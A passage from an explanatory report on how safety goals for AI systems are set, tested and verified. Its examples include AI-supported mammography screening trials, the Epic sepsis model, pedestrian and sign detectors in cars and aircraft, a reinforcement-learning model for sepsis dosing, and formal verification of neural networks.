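Suppose a stricter threshold gave the reader 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Among the 10,000 women, it would miss 12 cancers and raise 199 false alarms. The looser threshold in the table finds six more cancers but also raises 298 more false alarms, or about 50 for each extra cancer. It is the better choice only if missing a cancer is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

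Testing an AI on images cannot determine that ratio. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German screening programme, notes that finding more cancers at screening allows more effective treatment, while false alarms cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary, invasive and costly procedures. Patients, doctors and those who pay for screening may weigh these benefits and harms differently.

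A clinic's capacity for follow-up examinations can also determine which threshold it uses. The looser threshold would recall 5.5% of women for further examination and the stricter one 2.5%. The Swedish clinic studied in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) had been recalling about 2.1%, so the looser threshold would have more than doubled its follow-up work unless radiologists dismissed many of the alarms.

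### What to compare the device with

An acceptance criterion such as "no more missed cancers than today" needs a comparator. An existing device is the easiest, because developers can run the old and new software on the same stored images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the same mammogram-reading software this way. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed later, the shares were nearly equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. Such a comparison shows whether an update is an improvement, but not whether either version helps patients.

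If a device will work without a clinician, it makes sense to compare the AI alone with a clinician alone. Developers can also set fixed targets for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, the system met its preset targets, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

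Most AI systems that read mammograms advise a radiologist, so it is better to compare clinicians who have the AI with clinicians who don't than to measure the AI's accuracy alone. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The model alone scored 92%, but doctors who could use it scored 76%, only slightly higher than the 74% scored by those who could not. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a more accurate successor would still help only if doctors could tell when to follow it.

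The result also depends on the AI's role. It can replace one of two radiologists, sort images into those that need one reader and those that need two, or act as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read every image without seeing the AI's results, and any image with a high enough AI score went to joint review. Evidence that this arrangement is safe would not show that the AI can replace one of the two radiologists.

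### Non-inferiority and who sets the margin

A new device may be worth having even if it finds no more cancers than the current method, for example because it saves radiologists' time. Researchers then run a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The trial succeeds if the whole confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

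The researchers who design a trial usually choose its margin, though ethics reviewers and regulators can object to it. In the Swedish mammography trial, Lång and colleagues accepted at most 20% more interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round. They chose that figure by judging how many more late diagnoses would be tolerable in return for less work reading mammograms. With standard screening, the trial found 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% increase would mean about 35 more per 100,000 women.

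A wide margin makes it easier for a worse method to pass. Performance can also get worse over successive versions of a device. If developers compared each version only with the previous one, and each had 20% more interval cancers, the rate would double after four updates. Comparing every version with the original standard of care would prevent this.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of this trial, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists.

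The AI scored each examination in its group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists always made the final decision to recall a woman. The researchers planned a safety check after about 80,000 women and could have stopped the trial if radiologists had detected only 3 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with the usual 5. The rate in the AI group was 6.1 per 1,000, so the trial continued.

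The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
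| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so the trial met its goal. The AI also reduced the number of readings by about 44%.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) quotes a radiologist who calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

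The higher sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis. Researchers can count only the missed cancers that later come to light, known as interval cancers if they do so before the next screening round. They therefore calculate sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these estimates, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next round. All of them raise the measured sensitivity, but while some may have been dangerous cancers caught early, others may never have caused symptoms, in which case finding them exposed women to treatment they did not need.

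There is evidence for each explanation. At the safety check, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, compared with 38 in the other group. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, and Lång and colleagues considered the higher number a possible sign of overdiagnosis. But an expert panel points out in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that most of the additional cancers in the trial were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. The trial cannot settle the question because it did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

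The trial also does not show that the AI could work alone, since a radiologist read every examination. The readings took place at one centre, with one type of X-ray machine, one version of the software and mostly experienced radiologists. Pickover (2026), in *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases*, reports that a different AI reader increased detection by 10.4% in a UK trial. The case for the AI is strong for the intended use that the Swedish researchers tested, because the workload fell by nearly half and interval cancers did not rise beyond the limit they had set.

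### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital alarm for sepsis shows the risk of using a device widely without such a test. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently.

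A validation published in 2021 covered 38,455 hospital stays. According to Sánchez, the model detected only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Guessing would give 0.5. Clinicians had not noticed how poorly the model performed because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot count the cases it misses across a hospital.

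The goal behind the model was also questionable. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that using antibiotics as a predictor was one cause of the poor results. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point adds little. They also mention that Epic had judged the model against non-clinical outcome labels. A more useful goal would be to warn of a stated share of sepsis cases before clinicians recognise them, with a limit on false alerts.

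Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, where its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When they set the threshold to detect 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly double the share for the original. The typical correct warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system.

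The new version is clearly better, but the results do not show that it is good enough. At that threshold it still misses 40% of cases, and most of its alerts are false. The figures also leave out the 10% to 30% of cases in which the patient developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The study measured predictions and did not test whether the alerts improved survival.

Accuracy in one hospital is also a poor guide to the right alert threshold in another. To detect 60% of cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while another needed 37. A hospital that copied the higher threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

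### Performance for each group of patients

An average can hide poor performance for some patients. Suppose six of the 60 cancers in the earlier example are in women with extremely dense breasts, which can conceal a tumour on an X-ray. If the reader finds three of those six and 51 of the other 54, its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it misses half the cancers in that group. Six cancers are also too few to measure the group's sensitivity precisely, because the 95% interval for three out of six runs from 12% to 88%. To make a claim about such a group, a developer has to collect enough cases from it.

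The goal must also state what counts as fair performance. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that in the Swedish trial, sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. For these women, AI therefore meets the goal that no group should be worse off than under existing care, but not the goal that every group should have the same sensitivity, since the average was 80.5%. The first goal seems the better minimum, because insisting on the second could keep a helpful device from the women who gain most from it. The researchers did not collect data on ethnicity, so neither goal can be tested for ethnic groups in this trial.

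Sometimes the bias comes from what developers train a model to predict. Sánchez describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a US algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original algorithm predicted costs accurately, so testing its cost predictions would not have revealed the harm.

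### When clinicians rely too much on the AI

Radiologists can protect patients from an AI's errors only if they notice the errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real device would have, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a clinic.

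Missed cancers may be a greater concern, because a reader who sees no warning may search less carefully. In a small study of ten UK screening readers, also in Sánchez's review, readers found 71% of the cancers that an AI had missed when they worked alone, but only 39% when they had its help. At these rates, about two of the six cancers missed in the earlier example would remain undetected if the radiologist worked independently, and about four if the radiologist relied on the AI. Twice as many women would be falsely reassured, even though the software's sensitivity would be 90% in both cases.

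The Swedish researchers tried to use this influence. They expected radiologists who knew the scores to recall fewer healthy women with low scores and miss fewer cancers among women with high ones. The false-alarm rate did not change. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful over-reliance but warned that it could develop as radiologists come to trust the software.

Long use may also weaken clinicians' own skills. Sánchez cites a study of four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so other changes could explain the fall. A safety goal for an AI assistant should still cover how well clinicians perform without it, because software sometimes fails. By the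 time of the Swedish safety check, the AI had been unable to score 306 of about 40,000 examinations, and radiologists had to read those without it.

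## Deriving requirements for the learned component

A limit on collisions per million kilometres, or on missed cancers per thousand women, applies to a whole car or screening programme and does not specify how well the neural network inside must perform. Engineers therefore use the safety goal to derive a requirement for the network that a tester can check.

### From "do not hit pedestrians" to the detector

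The steps below use invented figures for a car that travels at up to 50 km/h and has a camera that takes ten images a second.

1. Find the causes of the hazard. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian because the detector misses the person, reports them too late or puts them in the wrong place, or because the brakes do not respond to a correct report.
2. Establish the detector's role. If only the camera can trigger the brakes, every missed pedestrian is a potential collision. A second sensor or an attentive driver would allow a higher miss rate, but only if they notice the people whom the camera misses.
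3. Work out the range and time. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, and it needs 13.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the detector has half a second to report the pedestrian and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to act, the car travels a further 11.1 metres before it slows. The detector therefore has to work from about 25 metres.
4. Set the permitted miss rate. Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 kilometres, and the acceptance criterion allows one collision from a missed pedestrian every 10 million kilometres. The detector may then miss one in 10,000 of these pedestrians.
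5. State the conditions. These figures assume a dry road. On a wet one, where the car might manage only 5 metres per second squared, the range rises to about 30 metres.

On dry city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the detector must therefore report a pedestrian in the car's path within half a second of the person being 25 metres away, in all but one in 10,000 encounters.

The range follows from physics, but the permitted miss rate depends on an estimate of how often people get in the way. If the car has to brake for somebody every 100 kilometres, the permitted rate falls to one in 100,000. Meeting the requirement would not protect a child who runs out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, because the car cannot stop in that distance even with a perfect detector. Avoiding that collision takes a separate requirement on the software that chooses the speed, such as a rule to slow down beside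 parked vans.

### Misses that share a cause

Developers usually measure misses per image, so they need to convert between the two rates. The detector has half a second, or five images, to find the pedestrian. If it misses a pedestrian in 5% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all five would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, which is about 300 times lower than the requirement allows.

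But the images are not independent, because they show the same person in the same coat against the same wall, a tenth of a second apart. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in every image they appear in, perhaps because their clothes blend into the background, and misses everyone else in about 4% of images at random. The miss rate still averages 5% per image, but the detector never reports 1% of pedestrians, which is 100 times the permitted rate.

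| | Independent misses | 1% of pedestrians missed in every image |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per image | 5% | 5% |
| Pedestrians missed in all of 5 images | 3 in 10 million | 1 in 100 |
| Pedestrians missed in all of 10 images | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 100 |

Doubling the camera's frame rate would seem to solve the problem under the first assumption but would change nothing under the second. The safety requirement should therefore limit the share of pedestrians whom the detector fails to report in time, counting each person once. It should also set separate limits for groups such as children and wheelchair users, since one group may account for most of that 1%. Misses per image are still useful for comparing versions of a network during development.

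Testing takes more data when the requirement counts people instead of images. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a miss, using the same formula that gives the number of miles a fleet must drive without a fatal crash. The encounters have to involve different people and places, because a thousand images of one man crossing one street count as one encounter.

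In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) caution against relying on recall, also called sensitivity. They cite work showing that high recall does not directly mean safe operation, because the consequences of a miss depend on the situation. Missing a speed limit sign, for example, is less dangerous on an empty road than on a busy one.

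Shared causes of error matter in breast screening too. Suppose an AI reader misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist misses 20%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 2% of cancers. But dense tissue can hide a tumour from both. If the radiologist missed every cancer that the AI missed, they would both miss the same 10%.

### A worked example from aviation

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives the acceptable miss rate for a sign detector from an aircraft safety target. The system uses a camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew if they approach one. Pilots also watch for the signs, so safety engineers rated a missing alert as a minor failure, which may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. They then used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into possible causes, to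 work out the detector's share of that limit. With an average of two signs per flight, this allows the detector to fail to confirm a sign up to 2 times in 10,000.

Aviation engineers do not normally assign failure probabilities to software. A program always gives the same output for the same input, so they rely on a rigorous development process to remove errors. A trained network that no longer learns also behaves this way, but Pai argues that it still makes sense to assign it a failure probability, which describes how often the network receives inputs that it gets wrong. The probability therefore depends on the airport and the weather as well as on the network.

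The rest of the derivation goes as follows:

- The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 66 metres to stop. The detector has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres in which to find the sign.
- The system takes 12 images in that time and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.
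- The system therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12

- This equals 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, which leaves a margin and gives a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000.
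- To measure the miss rate to within 0.012, with a 0.1% chance of a larger error, testers need at least 26,393 independent images.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive video images are not independent. The independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which testers must then check on realistic image sequences. This check is essential because a network that misses the same one sign in ten in every image, and always detects the rest, also has a miss rate of 0.1 per image. But it fails to confirm 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. That limit is the requirement that protects the aircraft, and testing it directly would take about 15,000 approaches without a failure.

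The confirmation rule also affects false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work. If false alarms occurred independently in 1% of images, requiring detections in three of five images would cut needless braking from 360 times an hour to less than once an hour. But at 5% misses per image, the chance of failing to confirm a real pedestrian would rise from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 860, which is too high to meet the requirement. Developers therefore have to choose the rule and the miss rate together.

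### Using human sight as the standard

A miss rate does not specify which images the detector must handle. Rain, glare and blur make pedestrians harder to see, and in bad enough conditions nobody could reasonably expect the detector to find them. Hu, Marsso and colleagues propose human sight as the dividing line in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). According to Pai, they identify image changes that do not affect how well people see, and use these to set and verify requirements for the learned component. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe an earlier study that applied the same principle to geometric changes.

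Suppose testers add more and more artificial fog to a set of street images, and people keep finding the pedestrians until the contrast has fallen by 60%. The detector would then have to perform as well at any contrast loss up to 60% as it does on the clear images. The method fills part of the specification gap because the test uses people's ability to recognise a pedestrian in place of a definition of one.

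This method works best for changes that testers can apply to an existing image, such as fog, and less well for those they can't, such as a person wearing a carnival costume. The result may also depend on how the experiment is run, since a volunteer studying a still image has more time than a driver. Human sight is also only a minimum standard. Drivers overlook people at night, so a car that has to cause fewer collisions than human drivers may need to detect pedestrians that drivers cannot see. Similarly, an AI reader that found only the tumours a radiologist can see would add little to an attentive radiologist's reading.

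### The missing requirement in the Uber crash

Developers can meet every requirement they have written and still have overlooked one that the system needed. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the 2018 Uber crash as a notable example of an accident linked to poor requirements. The test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

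The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, so their range was sufficient. However, the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between categories such as "vehicle" and "bicycle" and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict that she would enter the car's path. The design also relied on a human operator as a second safeguard, and the investigators named the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause of the crash.

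A requirement to detect pedestrians "on or near a crossing", like the example from Hawkins and colleagues, would not have covered her. A more robust requirement would be to avoid any person-sized object moving into the car's path, however the software classifies it. The software would then not need to decide whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. But the car might brake more often for harmless objects, such as a drifting plastic sheet.

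### Searching for failures

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a way to find such gaps before anyone is hurt. Their framework, REAL, starts from a standard idea in requirements engineering: if the assumptions about the world hold and the system behaves as specified, the requirements should be satisfied. They treat every failure as evidence that the assumptions, the specification or the requirements need to change. Engineers repeat three steps:

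1. They generate driving scenes from a grammar, a set of rules for combining road users, surroundings and behaviour. A search program favours scenes that lead to collisions, late braking or needless braking in a simulator.
2. They discard failures that lie outside the ODD and group the rest by cause, such as "pedestrian too small".
3. They change the system, refine the requirement or restate the ODD, and then search again.

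Restating the ODD to exclude extreme fog is legitimate, because the car need not drive itself in those conditions. Excluding children would be an evasion, since they use the same streets as adults.

The researchers tried the framework on a simulated car that used YOLOv5, a common detection network, which they had trained on general photographs. The network consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. It also performed poorly in fog and, in at least one case, reacted late to an adult in bright clothes. The researchers then compared several remedies.

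| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger version of the network | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short range |
| Retraining with 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the scenes with children that had failed before fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful stops in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Retraining with 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
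| Partial braking from 30% confidence and full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

The fourth remedy left the network unchanged. Because the requirement applied to the whole braking system, the developers could compensate for a weak detector, which a requirement on the detector alone would not have allowed. But Bennaceur and colleagues give no rate of needless braking for this version, and a car that starts to brake at 30% confidence may often brake needlessly.

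The 8% is also based on only two collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. Both the retraining and the tests used simulated children, so the retrained network may do less well with real ones. The researchers attribute the larger network's late braking to slower processing, but that network took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image. A car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres in that time, so there was probably another cause as well.

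Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they involved no real stakeholders and did not compare REAL with another process. The experiments therefore show that the method can be carried out, but not that it finds more gaps than ordinary testing. The researchers also accept that the search covers only what the grammar can express. The search could have revealed Uber's missing requirement only if somebody had written the grammar to include people who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

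The contrast between 1,000 and 50 examples suggests that developers also need requirements for the training data. Shahbeigi and Hawkins report that researchers commonly ask for data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. These words mean little without a benchmark to compare the data with, and the survey found only one framework that supplies one. Labels also vary. In one experiment, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their second labels were on average only 81% consistent with their first.

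### Limiting abrupt dose changes in sepsis treatment

Hazard analysis can also change what a medical model learns. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) started with a published model that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The model's developers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the highest reward. In the version that Jia and colleagues adapted, the model received its main reward when a patient survived 90 days, and smaller rewards based on organ function and blood lactate.

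The researchers first defined the model's role. A doctor chooses a dose, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Jia (2021) explains in her thesis, *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare*, that this order lets researchers count how often the advice turns a correct decision into a wrong one.

Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive care consultant then went through the treatment process with a list of prompts, such as "omission", "late" and "incorrect". They identified six hazards for vasopressors, including no dose, the wrong drug and a sudden change of dose. Jia and colleagues examined the last of these in detail. A sharp drop in the dose can cause dangerously low blood pressure, while a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm.

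Working backwards from that hazard, they found 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor who accepts bad advice. Five concerned the model's design and training, and these led to requirements for it. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be close to clinicians' practice. Others included a training penalty for hazardous behaviour and inputs that let the model control sudden dose changes.

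The original model did not meet the main requirement. In a test set of 2,160 patients, doctors had changed the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute from one step to the next at least once for 3% of patients. The model recommended such a change for 35%. Its reward had not discouraged abrupt changes.

Jia and colleagues made two main changes. They gave the model the change from the previous dose as an extra input, and they added a term to the cost that training tries to minimise:

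penalty = λ × max(|new dose − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows in proportion to any excess. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the other training objectives. After retraining, the share of patients with a large change fell from 35% to 8%.

This is a substantial improvement, and it came from a requirement that would not have been apparent from a measure of overall performance. It is less clear whether 8% is good enough, because it is nearly three times the doctors' rate and "close to clinicians' practice" does not set a numerical limit. The researchers judged that the new model met the requirement, but a limit fixed in advance would have made that judgement more convincing.

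Some potentially dangerous dose changes also fall below the threshold. The model chooses among five dose levels, with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. A jump from zero to the top level counts as a large change and is penalized. A jump from 0.04 to the top level could be almost as dangerous for the patient, but the change is 0.746, just below the threshold, so it is not penalized.

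"Sudden change of dose" is easy to express in numbers, unlike "pedestrian". Developers could add a simple check outside the model that blocks any recommended change above the limit, and engineers could verify that check by conventional methods. Blocking might sometimes be wrong, since doctors did make large changes for 3% of patients. The check could instead ask the doctor to confirm the dose. Either version would limit the hazard more reliably than a training penalty, which only discourages sudden changes. The study used past records and did not test whether the modified model improves survival.

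### Requirements that fall behind the model

Companies have to repeat this work whenever they change the model, the sensors or the conditions of use. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners from the vehicle industry and three researchers about how this works in practice. They use "requirements debt" to mean incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that cause more work and risk later.

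The interviews indicate that developers often retrain networks faster than they update the specification. The specification then describes a system that no longer exists, and tests of new behaviour accumulate. New functions also bring requirements that nobody writes down. For example, when a detector starts to predict where people will walk, somebody has to decide how far ahead and how accurately it must predict. A new camera can invalidate earlier calibration and test results, even if the written requirement stays the same.

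One machine-learning engineer said that a new version may perform worse in some respect if a more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. This rule is sensible for average performance, but it works for safety only if the team knows which requirement the loss affects. For example, a detector that finds more adults but fewer children may perform better on average and still breach a limit for children.

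Traceability should reveal such a breach, but Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete methods for tracing requirements through a learned component. They favour attaching an argument to each link that explains why meeting the lower requirement satisfies the higher one. For the pedestrian detector, that argument would include the stopping distance and the assumption about how misses are related, so engineers who changed the brakes or the network could see what to recheck. Burton, Hodge and colleagues (2025), who studied an automated lane-centring function, also consider traceable requirements one of the biggest challenges for learned components.

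The interviews show how requirements fall behind, but not how often this happens or whether it has caused accidents. Most of the organisations are in the Swedish vehicle industry, and Saeeda and Abraham do not claim that their findings are statistically representative.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

All the requirements above apply only within the ODD or intended use, so the system also needs a requirement to recognise when it has left those limits. Developers call this out-of-distribution detection: finding inputs that differ from those for which they built the model. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, distinguish three situations, which they illustrate with a European traffic sign detector:

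- The input lies outside the ODD, such as a Chinese traffic sign.
- The input lies inside the ODD, but the training data barely cover it, such as a rare European sign.
- The training data cover the input, but the network has not learned it, for instance because the developers chose training settings that gave the best average score.

Conditions can also drift from those in the training data. If developers train a detector on daytime images and drivers use it at night, the definition of a pedestrian stays the same, but the images look different. A dirty lens or a loose camera mount can have a similar effect while the car is well within its operational design domain (ODD).

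Some limits are easy to check without machine learning, such as the type of X-ray machine named in an image file or a car's position on a map of permitted roads. Fog and unusual pedestrians are harder to check because the system has to judge them from images. A usable requirement states which conditions the system must recognise, how quickly, with how many false alarms, and what should happen next.

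Like the detector, a monitor may raise too many false alarms. Waiting for several flagged images in a row before responding removes random false alarms, but not those with a shared cause, such as low sun that dazzles the camera for minutes. Waiting also uses up time that the car may need to stop.

A more basic limit is that a detector can be wrong about images that are not unusual. It may correctly detect a person in a strange hat but miss a child in an ordinary coat. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would probably flag the hat and not the child, particularly if the training data contained many such children and the network had failed to learn from them. If the monitor relies on the same internal signals as the detector, it may also miss the same cases. Testers cannot try every unfamiliar input, because they can only test the ones they think of.

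The response to an alarm also differs between the two fields. A clinic can have a radiologist read the image without the AI, but a moving car has to slow down or pull over safely, and may have to rely on the same camera that triggered the alarm.

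## Writing a requirement as a mathematical property and proving it

Tests show how often a detector misses pedestrians in the encounters that testers sample, but not how it handles inputs that nobody has tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set at once. To attempt one, engineers first have to write the requirement as a formal property, which is definitely true or false of a given network. The usual form is

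for every input x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network, X is the set of inputs that the requirement covers, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs.

A program called a verifier then tries to prove or refute the statement. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines the verifier's task as a search for an input in X whose output is unsafe. Such an input is a counterexample that refutes the property, and showing that none exists proves it. The verifier may also run out of time before it does either.

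For the pedestrian detector, X should contain every image of a person in the car's path, which runs into the specification gap.

### Local robustness

Researchers usually get around the gap by starting from a single image that a person has already labelled. Let x₀ be a street image with the label "pedestrian". The network is locally robust at x₀ if

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies f_pedestrian(x) > f_k(x) for every other label k

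The left-hand side means that no pixel of x differs from the same pixel of x₀ by more than ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with the value 100 may take any value from 92 to 108, and all the other pixels may change at the same time. Researchers call the set of images that meet this condition a ball around x₀. The right-hand side means that the network still gives "pedestrian" the highest score.

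The property relies on the label of one image and on the assumption that small changes to the pixels do not alter what the image shows, so it needs no definition of a pedestrian. The same formula works for a tumour. Hadad and colleagues say that robustness is the property researchers study most, and this wide applicability helps explain why.

The assumption can fail in a mammogram, where a faint tumour may be only a few brightness levels lighter than the tissue around it. A change of eight levels could erase the tumour, and an AI reader that still reported cancer would then be wrong. A small ε avoids this problem but makes the ball very narrow. A pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more than eight levels, so an image taken a second later lies outside the ball.

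Researchers repeat the proof for many test images and report certified accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly and robustly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several networks trained to make such proofs possible. One, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, is right on 83.5% of test images, and a verifier could certify 66.0% for ε = 2. A network trained for ε = 8 is right on only 57.2% and certified on 35.5%. These results were state of the art for this kind of training, but a developer would have to give up a lot of ordinary accuracy to get the wider guarantee.

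### Requirements on physical quantities

Engineers can write a safety requirement directly when a network's inputs are measurements instead of pixels. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

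One of the ten standard properties concerns an aircraft that is nearly straight ahead and approaching:

- X: the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, flying towards this one, and both are fast.
- Y: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The property doesn't have to define what an aircraft is, because other parts of the system have already detected the aircraft and measured its position. Someone still had to choose the limits of 1,500 and 1,800 feet, and if the sensors report the wrong distance, the proof applies to that distance and not the actual one.

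Researchers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 cases. Early attempts took between seconds and days per case, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and refuted it in 47.

Some medical requirements have the same form. For the sepsis model that recommends drug doses, X could be every combination of patient measurements within stated ranges, and Y every recommendation that differs from the previous dose by no more than the 0.75 threshold used in the model's training. The retrained model would not satisfy this property, because it still recommended larger changes for some patients, but a verifier could help its developers find which combinations of measurements lead to those changes.

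### How a proof works

Most of the networks in this section are built from a simple function called ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Take a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method finds a range for each part separately. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It adds two maximums that cannot occur together, since the first needs x = 1 and the second needs x = −1.

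Splitting the problem on the sign of x removes the slack:

- If x is zero or more, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at most 1.
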